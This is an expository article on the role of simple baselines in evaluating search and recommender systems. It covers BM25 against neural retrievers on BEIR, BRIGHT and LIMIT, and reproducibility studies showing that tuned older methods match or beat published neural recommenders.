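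Thakur and colleagues used BM25 with default settings as the reference for all the other systems. They had also tried BM25 from another program and BM25 with RM3, but neither did better. They published BM25's score on every dataset, which makes it a built-in baseline.

Several of BM25's competitors were dense retrievers. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into an embedding, which is a single list of numbers, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It can compute the document embeddings in advance, so searching is fast. A cross-encoder is slower because it reads the query and a document together, so Thakur and colleagues used one only to reorder BM25's top 100 results. ColBERT falls between the two, with an embedding for each word or word piece rather than one for the whole text.

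| System | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO | Average difference from BM25 on the 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | – |
| DPR (dense) | 0.177 | −47.7% |
| ANCE (dense) | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B (dense) | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| BM25 + cross-encoder | 0.413 | +11% |

All of these neural systems except DPR had been trained on MS MARCO, and they beat BM25 easily there. On the other datasets, every dense retriever did worse than BM25 on average. TAS-B beat DPR on 17 of the 18 datasets and ANCE on 14, which would have looked like solid progress in a paper that compared only dense retrievers. The BM25 scores showed that, on average, BM25 would have been the better choice for documents unlike the training data.

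The cross-encoder scored higher than BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets, but it took about 450 milliseconds per query on a graphics card, compared with 20 milliseconds for BM25 on an ordinary processor.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the dense retrievers because the makers of many BEIR datasets had used keyword search to choose which documents to judge, and unjudged documents count as irrelevant. In TREC-COVID, a set of COVID-19 papers, Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had never seen 31.8% of the documents in TAS-B's top-ten results, compared with 6.4% for BM25. The researchers judged the missing documents themselves, without knowing which system had found each one. BM25's score rose only from 0.656 to 0.668, while ANCE, which had nearly tied it, rose from 0.654 to 0.735. This was only one dataset, and TAS-B still trailed BM25 after the correction, but BEIR's averages probably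 make dense retrieval look somewhat worse than it was.

By 2026 the averages are out of date anyway. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) presents Gaggle, a neural model that reorders BM25's top 100 results. Its mean score on seven BEIR datasets is 0.547, and BM25's scores in the original BEIR table average 0.407 on the same seven. Dense retrievers have moved ahead too. In *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a Qwen3 embedding model scores higher than BEIR's original BM25 on all seven datasets tested. Five datasets appear in both papers:

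| nDCG@10 | BM25 (2021) | BM25 + cross-encoder (2021) | Gaggle (2026) | Qwen3 embedding (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.757 | 0.859 | 0.892 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 0.236 | 0.347 | 0.455 | 0.467 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.688 | 0.790 | 0.699 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| SCIDOCS (citations) | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.227 |

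It is harder to say how much of this improvement would carry over to unfamiliar documents. Seven of the 18 datasets come with training examples, and developers have had five years to choose models by their BEIR scores. A high score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of generalization than a high score in 2021 was.

BM25 can still win on new and specialized material. *FormBench* (2026) tests search in patents that describe chemical and other formulations. On one of its two collections, BM25 scored 0.375, while the best open embedding model without extra training scored 0.232. Four commercial embedding services scored below 0.01. The benchmark's makers generated the queries from the patent passages, and they acknowledge that the shared vocabulary gave BM25 an advantage. The commercial scores are also low enough to suggest a possible problem with the setup.

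### BRIGHT and questions that need reasoning

Queries in BEIR mostly call for documents on the same subject, but sometimes the useful document is about something else. A programmer stuck on a puzzle about delivery routes may need the solution to a puzzle about seating plans, because the same algorithm solves both. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such cases, with 1,384 queries in 12 datasets. Seven datasets use questions from the StackExchange forums and count the web pages cited in good answers as the right documents. The other five cover code and mathematics. For the forum questions, annotators also used Google to find unhelpful pages on the same topic, so that matching the topic was not enough.

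BM25 averaged an nDCG@10 of 14.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The three smaller embedding models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, scored between 13.7 and 14.9. The best model, a Qwen embedding model with 7.7 billion parameters, scored 22.5. The text of the paper gives the top score as 24.3, which does not match its results table. Another large model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, had led a public ranking with 59.0 on BEIR's datasets but scored 18.3 here.

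That drop from 59.0 to 18.3 already shows that BRIGHT is hard. Readers need the BM25 score to see that the smaller neural models did no better than word matching and that the large ones beat it by a few points.

Su and colleagues then had language models reason about each question before the search and used the resulting text as the query. This raised average scores by up to 12.2 points, and BM25 gained the most. With reasoning written by GPT-4, BM25 had the highest score of any retriever tested, although every score was still below 30. They suggest that the embedding models had not been trained on queries like these, whereas BM25 can handle any text. So BM25 did poorly on the original questions largely because of how they were worded.

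Reranking was less reliable on BRIGHT than on BEIR. A cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO and closely related to the one that did best on BEIR lowered BM25's average score on BRIGHT from 14.3 to 8.3 when it reordered the top 100 documents. GPT-4 raised the average to 17.0 on the same task.

In 2026 researchers are using agents on BRIGHT. These are language models that run a search, read the results and decide what to search for next. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), from NVIDIA and the University of Edinburgh, reports that an agent gained 8.7 points of nDCG@10 over an ordinary search with the same embedding model, and that it was competitive on BRIGHT's leaderboard. The agent took an average of 107.4 seconds per query, 160 times as long as the ordinary search. A successor to BRIGHT, BRIGHT-Pro, keeps only the StackExchange part because, according to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*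 (2026), the code and theorem questions depend too heavily on specialized syntax and formal logic to test general-purpose search well.

### LIMIT, a simple task that embedding models fail

By contrast, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, made the questions as easy as possible for a person to answer. Each of the 50,000 documents in their LIMIT dataset lists things that an invented person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two documents are correct.

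BM25 came close to a perfect score. The leading embedding models struggled to reach 20% on recall@100, the share of correct documents that appear in the first 100 results.

Weller and colleagues had designed the dataset around a mathematical limit. Suppose a dense retriever represents every text by d numbers, scaled so that every embedding has length 1, and scores a document by multiplying its numbers with the query's and adding up the results. For each possible set of k documents, there should be some query for which those k documents all outscore the rest by at least 2γ. The embeddings can achieve this for all sets of k out of n documents only if

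```
number of possible sets = C(n, k)  ≤  (1 + 1/γ)^d
```

Each set of documents needs its own query, and any two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points can be that far apart on a sphere in d dimensions, so if d is too small, some combinations of documents can never be the top results for any query. BM25 can also be thought of as using a vector, but that vector has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary.

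To make the combinations as dense as possible, the designers used nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of 46 documents as correct answers. The other documents in the 50,000-document collection are distractors.

The theorem does not explain the whole failure. For 46 documents, k = 2 and γ = 0.1, the formula requires only 3 dimensions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly by computer to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough. The real models had between 1,024 and 4,096, yet they could not solve even a version with just the 46 documents. Models with more dimensions did score higher, but the researchers suspect that the models' design has other weaknesses too. Unfamiliar material does not seem to be the main cause, because training a model on similar examples raised its recall@10 from almost zero to only 2.8%.

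Without BM25, ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key could have explained the low scores. BM25's near-perfect score rules out explanations like these. It also makes the failure embarrassing, which is probably one reason BM25 was included.

The task does suit BM25 unusually well, because the query and the right documents share the exact word. The designers had even used BM25 to find and remove items that overlapped. In a version of the 46-document set with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and ended up below most of the embedding models. Qwen3's fell by 38.9%. LIMIT is good evidence that single embeddings have a blind spot, and poor evidence that keyword search is better in general. (Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly.)

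### Do agents need more than keyword search?

An agent can make up for a poor search by searching again with different words. The BRIGHT experiment with GPT-4 suggests that this should help BM25 in particular. Some researchers now ask whether capable agents need embeddings at all.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) compared embeddings with BM25 for searching computer code. In one-shot search, embeddings were better overall, although BM25 did better on 24% of the queries in one dataset and 21% in another. Choosing the better method for each query would have added about 0.09 to nDCG@10. But when trained classifiers and language models tried to predict the better method from the query, they did about as well as chance.

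The search method mattered much less to an agent that had to find and edit the right files. On 96 tasks, its success rate varied by only about 0.04 between embeddings, a keyword index and grep, a decades-old command that finds exact strings of text. On 30 of those tasks, success ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across four setups that used three language models. A better language model therefore seems to help more than a better search tool, at least for this kind of work. But the samples are small (0.04 is about four tasks), and code is full of exact names, which suit keyword search.

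BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with 830 questions and about 100,000 documents, extends the use of built-in baselines to research agents. According to *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), the systems released for the benchmark pair the language models o3 and GPT-5 with either BM25 or a Qwen3 embedding model. Researchers can therefore compare the two search methods using the same language model, which a single BM25 score would not allow.

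### What a published BM25 score cannot show

A published score protects readers from a badly run baseline. *The Fusion Tax* compares the BM25 in Anserini, the toolkit used for BEIR, with a popular Python version. On TREC-COVID, Anserini's version scored 0.656 and the Python version scored 0.459. Authors who ran the Python version themselves could have reported a gain of more than 40% for ANCE, even though ANCE had only tied with BM25 on the original judgments.

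A BM25 score shipped with a benchmark can still make a new system look better than it is. At TREC in 2019, the best BERT run beat plain BM25 by 51% on passages, but it beat the best classical run by only 37%. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a much larger difference in a contest to find the sources of plagiarized text. The organizers' BM25 baseline scored an nDCG@10 of 0.477, while one team scored 0.699 with BM25 after splitting the texts into segments. A neural system scoring 0.60 would have easily beaten the official baseline while still scoring well below that team's BM25 run.

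A fixed baseline also becomes easier to beat as the field improves. On TREC-COVID, a new model could now beat BM25 and still score well below the 2021 cross-encoder. Authors can find scores for stronger models without running those models. MTEB, a project that collects results for embedding models, has complete BEIR scores for 156 models, according to *UIBK-Embedding* (2026), which takes its own comparisons from MTEB.

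## Why did simple methods outperform neural recommenders?

Recommender researchers ran into the same problem in 2019, a few months after Lin published his complaint about search. Neural networks had come to dominate work on top-n recommendation within a few years, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues wanted to know how much the networks had improved on older, simpler methods.

"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" examined all 18 long papers that proposed a deep learning method for top-n recommendation at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018. If a paper's code or data was not public, the researchers wrote to all its authors and waited 30 days for an answer. They counted a paper as reproducible if the authors' own code ran with minimal changes and at least one dataset was available, along with its training and test split or enough detail to recreate it. Only seven of the 18 papers qualified.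 RecSys, the one conference devoted to recommenders, had the lowest rate, with one of its seven papers reproducible.

In six of the seven cases, simple methods often scored higher than the new method. The exception, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simplest methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

### Testing each method on its own terms

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues repeated each paper's experiment with the paper's own data, split and metric, instead of putting all the methods through a single common test. A common test would have shown how the methods rank against each other. Their approach can't produce an overall ranking, but it does show whether each original claim holds up under conditions that the method's inventors chose.

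The researchers separated each paper's training code from its scoring code. They ran the neural method with the settings reported in the paper for each dataset. They then tuned several simple methods for each dataset, including the most-popular list and nearest-neighbour recommenders, and scored them with the same code. Where a neural method also used item descriptions, they added nearest-neighbour versions that did too.

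They also included two little-known methods based on random walks, P3α and RP3β. P3α treats the data as a network that links people to the items they chose. It steps from you to an item you chose, then to someone who chose it, then to an item that person chose. If you have watched two films, the chance of stepping to a particular one is 1/2. If that film has four viewers, the chance of stepping to a particular viewer is 1/4, and if she has watched five films, the chance of stepping to a particular one of them is 1/5. This path adds 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.025 to the last film's score, which is the sum over all such paths to it. P3α raises each step's probability to a power α, which is 1 in this example. RP3β also divides the score by the film's popularity raised to a power β, so that a blockbuster doesn't top everyone's list just because many paths lead to it.

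### The case of Collaborative Memory Networks

Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), presented at the 2018 SIGIR conference, extends the nearest-neighbour idea with a neural network. It combines matrix factorization with a learned weighting of similar users. Its inventors tested it on datasets of articles researchers saved on CiteULike, images people saved on Pinterest, and products people rated on the review site Epinions. They used a leave-one-out test, which hides an item the user chose and ranks it among 100 others the user had not chosen. In their paper, CMN beat every baseline on every measure.

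The table gives the hit rate for the top five places (HR@5) from the 2019 retest.

| | CiteULike | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-popular list | 0.1803 | 0.1668 | **0.5429** |
| User-based nearest neighbour | 0.8213 | 0.6886 | 0.3506 |
| Item-based nearest neighbour | 0.8116 | 0.6966 | 0.3821 |
| P3α | 0.8202 | 0.6871 | 0.3510 |
| RP3β | **0.8226** | **0.7018** | 0.3511 |
| CMN | 0.8069 | 0.6872 | 0.4195 |

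On CiteULike, all four personalized baselines beat CMN, and RP3β did best. The gap in hit rate was only about 2%, but on nDCG@5, which also accounts for rank, RP3β scored 0.7114 and CMN 0.6666. On Pinterest, CMN ranked in the middle. These differences are small, and the more important result is that CMN's added complexity brought no visible gain.

On Epinions, CMN beat all the personalized baselines. But a list of the most popular items, which the original paper had not included as a baseline, beat CMN by 0.54 to 0.42.

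A few products account for an unusually large share of the activity on Epinions. The hidden item is therefore often popular, while most of the 100 items ranked with it are obscure, so a system can find it by popularity alone. CMN's recommendations on Epinions were 8% to 25% more popular on average than those of the personalized baselines, which probably explains its lead over them.

In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues wrote that they could reproduce CMN's results on all three datasets. In their longer follow-up, however, they reported that they had to recreate the Epinions split from the CMN paper's description and could not match the original scores on it. The Epinions result therefore shows how badly a test can go wrong without a most-popular baseline, but it is weaker evidence about CMN's published scores.

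### From 18 papers to 26

The follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021), added two more conferences and stronger baselines. Of the 26 relevant papers it found, 12 were reproducible. Inquiries about most of the other 14 went unanswered. The retest took 41,000 training runs and 253 days of computing time.

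The added baselines were older machine-learning methods, mainly matrix factorization and linear models. One linear model, SLIM, uses a weighted sum of a person's other choices to predict whether they will choose an item. Nearest-neighbour and similar methods alone outperformed eight of the 12 neural methods. Adding matrix factorization and linear models raised that number to 11.

"Outperformed" does not mean beaten everywhere, as the individual results show.

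| Neural method | Result against the tuned baselines |
|---|---|
| CDL, CVAE | Each lost in three of four tests and won with very sparse data |
| NCF | Lost to nearest neighbour on Pinterest and to linear models on MovieLens |
| DMF | Lost on three datasets, clearly won on Amazon films |
| NeuRec | Lost on three datasets, won on one measure on a fourth |
| CoupledCF | Lost to linear models on MovieLens and to nearest neighbour on grocery data |
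| DELF | Lost on MovieLens; its large lead on Amazon music came from an odd test set |
| ConvNCF | Lost to nearest neighbour on Yelp, and on all but one measure on Gowalla |
| MCRec | Lost on the one dataset that could be checked |
| CMN | Lost on two datasets, and to the most-popular list on the third |
| SpectralCF | Lost on all three datasets once the split was random |
| Mult-VAE | Won on MovieLens, mixed on Netflix |

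Mult-VAE is the one that held up. It compresses a person's record into a short list of numbers, expands it again, and recommends the items that score highest in the expanded version. On MovieLens 20M, a large set of film ratings, it beat every baseline that existed when it was published, on every measure. Its nDCG@100 was 0.4158, against 0.4017 for SLIM. On Netflix data, SLIM had the higher nDCG@100, 0.3752 to 0.3730, but Mult-VAE had better recall (the share of a person's hidden items that the list contains). A year later, a linear model called EASER beat Mult-VAE's nDCG@100 on both datasets, with 0.4196 on MovieLens and 0.3890 on Netflix, although Mult-VAE kept a small edge in recall on MovieLens.

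DMF's win on Amazon films also looks real. DMF put the hidden film in the top ten 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not explain this and suggested investigating it, since the dataset has unusually many films for the amount of activity.

Two other apparent wins disappeared on closer inspection. DELF had a top-ten hit rate of 0.74 on Amazon music, about twice the best baseline's 0.38. But more than half of the test items never appeared in the training data. A method that learns only from people's choices cannot learn anything about such items, and DELF tended to rank them at the top. When the researchers left these items out of the test, DELF scored 0.33 and matrix factorization 0.37.

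SpectralCF did well on only one of its three datasets, the one for which its inventors had supplied the split. On that dataset, its recall in the 2019 study was 50% higher than the best baseline's. But the test set contained far more popular items than a random sample would. On a new random split, SpectralCF's recall in the top 20 was 0.1843, slightly below 0.1853 for a list of the most popular items and well below 0.2910 for RP3β. The inventors gave no explanation when asked.

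### How the papers came to report gains

The most striking cause was that the baselines were poorly tuned. The CMN paper included item-based nearest neighbour but left out the shrinkage term, and the NCF paper varied only the number of neighbours. The ConvNCF paper gave every factor-based baseline exactly 64 factors, although the best number differs between methods. Other papers copied settings from earlier work that had used different data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, since researchers who expect their own method to win have little reason to look for better settings for the baselines.

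Many papers also compared a neural method mainly with other neural methods. For example, CVAE appeared in 2017 as an improvement on CDL, a method from 2015. The 2021 study confirmed the improvement on a set of CiteULike articles, where CVAE's first 50 recommendations included 8.1% of a person's hidden articles, compared with 5.8% for CDL. But a nearest-neighbour method that used only the articles' content, and takes seconds to run, found 19.9%.

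NCF is an example of how a weak baseline spreads. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach note in *Methodological Issues in Recommender Systems Research* that every later paper in their 2019 sample used NCF as a baseline. Beating it became a sign of progress, although tuned older methods could already beat it.

Authors also had a lot of freedom in choosing the test. The 12 reproducible papers used 18 datasets between them, and list lengths ranged from 1 to 300. These choices can determine which method wins. On the same CiteULike articles, ordinary item-based nearest neighbour scored 9.9% in the first 50 recommendations, against 8.1% for CVAE. CVAE led in the first 100, with 15.7% against 14.4%, and in the first 300, with 36.9% against 23.0%. The CVAE paper tested lists of 50 to 300 recommendations without explaining why such long lists would be useful.

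Testing more measures also makes it more likely that a method will appear better by chance. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and researchers compare them on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Accuracy measures on the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a paper that reports only its best few measures would still overstate the evidence for its method.

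Some of the gains came from plain mistakes. Neural networks train in rounds, called epochs, and their scores go up and down from one to the next. At least seven of the 12 papers used the test data to choose which epoch to report, and some took different measures from different epochs. This inflates the new method's scores, because an epoch can do best on the test data partly by luck.

Few of these faults are specific to neural networks, as Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues stress. But neural networks do make careful comparison slower. On MovieLens 1M, a smaller set of film ratings, the main version of NCF took four hours to train on a machine with a graphics processor. SLIM took four minutes without one and EASER 12 seconds, and both were more accurate. An author using NCF as a baseline might well copy its settings rather than try 50 new ones. Training time is a much weaker excuse for not tuning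 the nearest-neighbour baselines.

### Was the comparison fair to the neural methods?

In the 2021 study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the baselines more than the neural methods. They tried 50 settings for each baseline. For the neural methods, they kept the settings from the original papers and reselected only the number of training rounds, except for SpectralCF, which they retuned because of the faulty split. This looks a lot like the original problem in reverse, with the researchers carefully tuning the methods they expected to do well.

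They answer that the inventors had already tuned the neural methods for these same datasets and measures. They also say that they set out to check published results against existing methods, not to look for better versions of the neural methods. After the 2019 paper came out, NCF's inventors sent them new settings and small changes to the training. These improved the scores slightly but did not change the conclusions.

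This is a good answer to whether the papers had demonstrated progress. If a paper claims that its method beats the state of the art, and a properly tuned older method scores higher than the paper's best configuration, the claim fails, whatever more tuning might later achieve. The answer is weaker on the question of which method is better. CMN trailed RP3β by only 0.015 in hit rate on Pinterest, and another round of tuning might have closed that gap. New settings would be much less likely to lift CDL from 5.8% to 19.9%.

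The results call for caution for a few other reasons. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not get close to NeuRec's published scores even with its inventors' help, so its losses may partly reflect a failed reproduction. Some baselines were also newer than the methods they beat. EASER, for example, dates from 2019, so no author in the sample could have compared with it, though the count of 11 does not depend on EASER because older methods beat the same neural ones. In 2019 the researchers planned to retune the neural methods in later work, but two years later they still used the reported settings for all but one.

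### A dot product against a neural network

Researchers at Google re-examined NCF, which many others had used as a baseline. Matrix factorization combines a user's factors with an item's through a multiply-and-add step called a dot product. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) had argued that this step limits matrix factorization, and proposed replacing it with a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that learns how to combine the two lists of factors. The best version, NeuMF, adds the network's output to that of a weighted dot product.

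The argument sounds convincing because a large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function, including a dot product, and so should do at least as well. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, using the original data splits and scoring code. They trained ordinary matrix factorization with the same loss function and sampling strategy as NCF, and tuned it on data kept separate from the test data.

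| | MovieLens 1M, HR@10 | MovieLens 1M, nDCG@10 | Pinterest, HR@10 | Pinterest, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | 0.7093 | 0.4349 | 0.8777 | 0.5576 |
| Matrix factorization, Ferrari Dacrema's version | 0.7111 | 0.4383 | 0.8762 | 0.5590 |
| Matrix factorization, Rendle's version | 0.7294 | 0.4523 | 0.8895 | 0.5794 |

Ferrari Dacrema's version of matrix factorization, which uses a different training procedure, only tied with NeuMF, while Rendle's version clearly beat it. So even researchers who had set out to tune their baselines properly understated what the method could do.

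The NeuMF scores in the table come from the 2021 retest, but Rendle and colleagues also compared their results with the scores that NCF's inventors had published, which avoids much of the fairness problem. Those published scores were probably too high, since the inventors had used the test data to pick the best training round. Matrix factorization still scored higher on both datasets, on both measures and with every number of factors, except that a version of NeuMF whose parts had first been trained separately had a better hit rate on MovieLens with 192 factors. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or other datasets might favour the neural methods.

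The original paper had actually included a close relative of matrix factorization, called GMF, and reported much lower scores for it. Rendle and colleagues suggest that poor setup was one reason and a small design change another. GMF gives each factor an extra weight:

```
ordinary score = sum over factors of        p × q
GMF score      = sum over factors of   w × p × q
```

Here p is the user's factor, q is the item's factor and w is the extra weight. (GMF also passes the sum through a function that does not change the order of the items.) Training normally includes a penalty on large factors, which keeps the model from memorizing its training data. In GMF the penalty applied to p and q but not to w. If you divide every p and q by 10 and multiply every w by 100, the predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls to a hundredth of what it was. Training can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily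 small without changing the predictions, so adding w, which seemed a harmless generalization, disabled the baseline's protection against memorization.

The neural network could in principle imitate the dot product, but it does worse because it has to learn from data what the dot product already has built in. With 64 factors and one of the layer sizes that Rendle and colleagues tried, the network has 73,728 numbers to learn just for combining the two lists of factors, whereas the dot product has none. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to predict the dot products of randomly generated lists. When the lists were fairly long, the networks had to be large and needed a lot of training data to predict accurately. Recommender datasets with a million or so recorded choices may not contain enough information for a network to learn both the dot product and something useful about people's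 tastes.

The result counts only against using a neural network in place of the dot product. Rendle and colleagues point out that many of the best networks for language and images use a dot product in their final layer. A neural network can still be a good way to produce the factors, for example from a description of the film.

In *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) compared neural and matrix-factorization models theoretically. They found that very large versions of the two can represent similar patterns, and that neither has a general advantage. The better model depends on the setting, including whether it has to make predictions for cases outside its training data. They also found that a fair test of such predictions has to correct for exposure bias, which arises because people can only choose items they have come across.

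### Newer neural methods

Later families of recommenders have drawn the same complaints. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) covers systems that try to infer what a person is looking for, such as a gift or a replacement part. None of the papers examined included code for its baselines. Most of the baselines were recent neural models, with only a few older methods such as matrix factorization, and many had not been properly tuned. Some authors also limited the number of factors the baselines could use, as ConvNCF's inventors had in 2018. Shehzad and colleagues concluded that even the latest models may have brought quite limited progress.

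Diffusion models, best known for generating images, were applied to recommendation more recently. They learn to turn random noise into realistic output step by step. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested several that researchers had adapted to top-n recommendation. According to the 2026 record of the study, well-tuned simpler baselines consistently beat the scores in the original papers. A careless rerun of the diffusion models can't explain this result, because the comparison uses the scores their inventors published.

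Benigni and colleagues also doubt that diffusion suits the task. An image generator is useful partly because it can produce many different pictures from one request. The standard recommender test compares a single list with the items a person actually chose, so variety is of little use. The papers they examined had kept the models' generative abilities to a minimum, so it is still unclear how a diffusion model would perform in a task that required those abilities. *Eval4DiRec* (2026), a newer framework for testing diffusion recommenders, also finds that practical details can substantially affect their performance.

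These studies are not entirely independent. Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach co-wrote the 2019 and 2021 papers and both of the 2025 ones. This makes the work on NCF by Rendle and colleagues more important, along with an earlier study by Rendle, Zhang and Koren that found similar problems in rating prediction. The samples also consist of research papers that tested methods on stored data, and the systems that large companies run may have far more information to learn from.

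Better scores on stored data may not matter much to users. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite several studies in which people did not like the more accurate algorithm's recommendations better. This caveat applies to nearest neighbour and matrix factorization as much as to neural networks. The retests therefore show that simple methods predict recorded choices well, but not whether people would prefer their recommendations.

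NeuMF is still regularly used as a comparison. The survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists it among a few methods that appear repeatedly, along with the most-popular list, matrix factorization and LightGCN, a neural method that works on the network of users and items. It is encouraging that the two simple methods are included, but their scores are only useful if researchers tune matrix factorization as carefully as Rendle and colleagues did.

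## Why is a simple baseline hard to run well?

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had every reason to get good scores out of old recommenders, yet their matrix factorization still fell short of the version from Google. Bias against the baseline can't explain that gap. In 2019, a year before the work on NCF, Rendle and colleagues had offered another explanation, which is that even simple methods are hard to run well. (The colleagues on this earlier paper were Li Zhang and Yehuda Koren, also of Google.)

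### Five years of results on MovieLens 10M

MovieLens 10M is a public set of about ten million film ratings. For five years, researchers had tested new methods on it the same way. They trained on a random 90% of the ratings, predicted the rest, and reported the RMSE (lower is better). Leading conferences published the results, which together showed steady progress and often included standard deviations.

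The baseline scores in these papers should have looked odd. RSVD and Biased MF are essentially the same method, plain matrix factorization, but one paper reported an RMSE of 0.8256 for RSVD and another reported 0.803 for Biased MF. A third paper reported 0.7830 for ALS-WR, which fits the same model with a different training algorithm. BPMF, a Bayesian version that averages over many plausible sets of factors, had been the best way to train matrix factorization on Netflix's data. In these papers, its score of 0.8197 was among the worst.

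Rendle and colleagues ran the old methods again.

| Method | RMSE as published | RMSE in the 2019 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix factorization | 0.8256 (as RSVD) | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 (as BPMF) | 0.7633 |
| Bayesian, plus the date of each rating | – | 0.7587 |
| Bayesian, plus the films each user rated | – | 0.7563 |
| Bayesian, plus both | – | 0.7523 |
| Bayesian, plus both and the users who rated each film | – | 0.7485 |
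| MRMA (2017), the best new method | 0.7634 | not rerun |

Plain matrix factorization beat four of the 11 new methods. The Bayesian version (BPMF) beat all of them, but its lead over MRMA is only 0.0001, which is a tie because one paper gave BPMF's standard deviation on this dataset as 0.0004. Even a tie is embarrassing for a field that had spent five years trying to improve on this baseline. The versions with added features are clearly ahead, and their main ideas date from 2008 and 2009. The best of them improves on MRMA by 0.0149, nearly as much as the new methods had gained between 2013 and 2017 (0.0181).

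The last three Bayesian versions use lists of who rated what, and these lists include entries from the test set, though not the ratings. Netflix Prize contestants had used the same information, but a real system can't know what you will watch next month. When Rendle and colleagues removed the test-set entries, the scores got slightly worse, but the lists were still very useful. The version that adds only dates doesn't use these lists, and it also beats MRMA.

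The plain version reached 0.7720 after a search of only eight settings, which combined four strengths of the penalty on large factors with two learning rates (how far each training step moves the factors). The ranges came from successful entries for the Netflix Prize. Increasing the number of factors from 64 to 512 reduced the error only slightly, from 0.7756 to 0.7720. Rendle and colleagues' main advantage over earlier researchers was experience. Koren had invented the models that add dates and lists of films, and Rendle had written the software.

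This supports their argument that experience matters, but it also means that experts tuned the old methods while the new ones kept their published scores. Rendle and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might improve the new methods too, but they seem right to reply that this would be further evidence of how hard such experiments are. The rerun shows that the published ranking was wrong, but it doesn't establish the correct one.

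### The Netflix Prize rewarded work on old methods

The Netflix Prize was for the first team to cut the RMSE of Netflix's own system, 0.9514, by 10%, which took about three years. An improvement of 0.01 was large, since the leading score fell only from 0.8712 in 2007 to 0.8616 in 2008.

Many Netflix Prize contestants used plain matrix factorization, and they kept finding better ways to run it. Simon Funk, who described his version online in 2006, had an RMSE of 0.93 on the practice ratings. Others soon reported 0.9227 and 0.9190. On the ratings Netflix kept secret, published scores for the same method ranged from 0.9094 down to 0.8985. Scores on the secret ratings were usually about 0.007 lower than on the practice ratings, so Funk's 0.93 corresponds to roughly 0.923. The method's error therefore fell by about 0.025 in total, more than twice the leaders' improvement from 2007 to 2008.

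Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to incentives. A contestant who got a lower error from a known method moved up the leaderboard. A researcher who did the same on MovieLens 10M would have had trouble publishing the result, because reviewers look for novelty. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases, and the contest also differed in having a prize and a secret test set.

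Results from later contests are consistent with this explanation. In *Why Are Deep Learning Models Not Consistently Winning Recommender Systems Competitions Yet?*, Jannach, Moreira and Oldridge (2020) point out that deep learning wins almost every comparison in research papers but not in contests such as the yearly RecSys Challenge. Each method in a contest is run by someone who wants to win with it, while a paper's author wants only one of the compared methods to win. Contest tasks may also differ from those in papers, so weak baselines may not fully explain the gap.

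### Why the usual safeguards are not enough

Most of the MovieLens papers followed good practice. Rendle and colleagues argue that three of the usual safeguards are each necessary but insufficient.

Small standard deviations can give readers false confidence. A statistical significance test checks whether a difference is larger than the random variation between runs, so it cannot detect a mistake that affects every run equally. BPMF's standard deviation was 0.0004, but the rerun changed its score by 0.0564, about 140 times as much.

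Shared code lets other people reproduce a score, even a bad one. The MovieLens data were public, the procedure was simple, and many programs could run the baselines. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a search benchmark on Indian knowledge systems, documents its baseline thoroughly. It specifies the BM25 program, the parameters (k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4), the text searched and how words are processed, and it releases the full ranking for anyone to rescore. The parameters were not tuned on the benchmark's questions, which would have been cheating. Anyone can check the BM25 score, but it doesn't show how well BM25 could do on this material.

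The third safeguard is a search over the method's settings, or hyperparameters, but it only covers the ranges the author thought of. The author has to decide whether to extend a range when the best value lies at its edge, and whether the best settings for a small model also suit a large one. Some choices are never part of the search, such as whether to shuffle the training data, subtract the average rating first, or stop training early. People who know the method do these things without thinking them worth reporting, so someone new to it may never learn about them.

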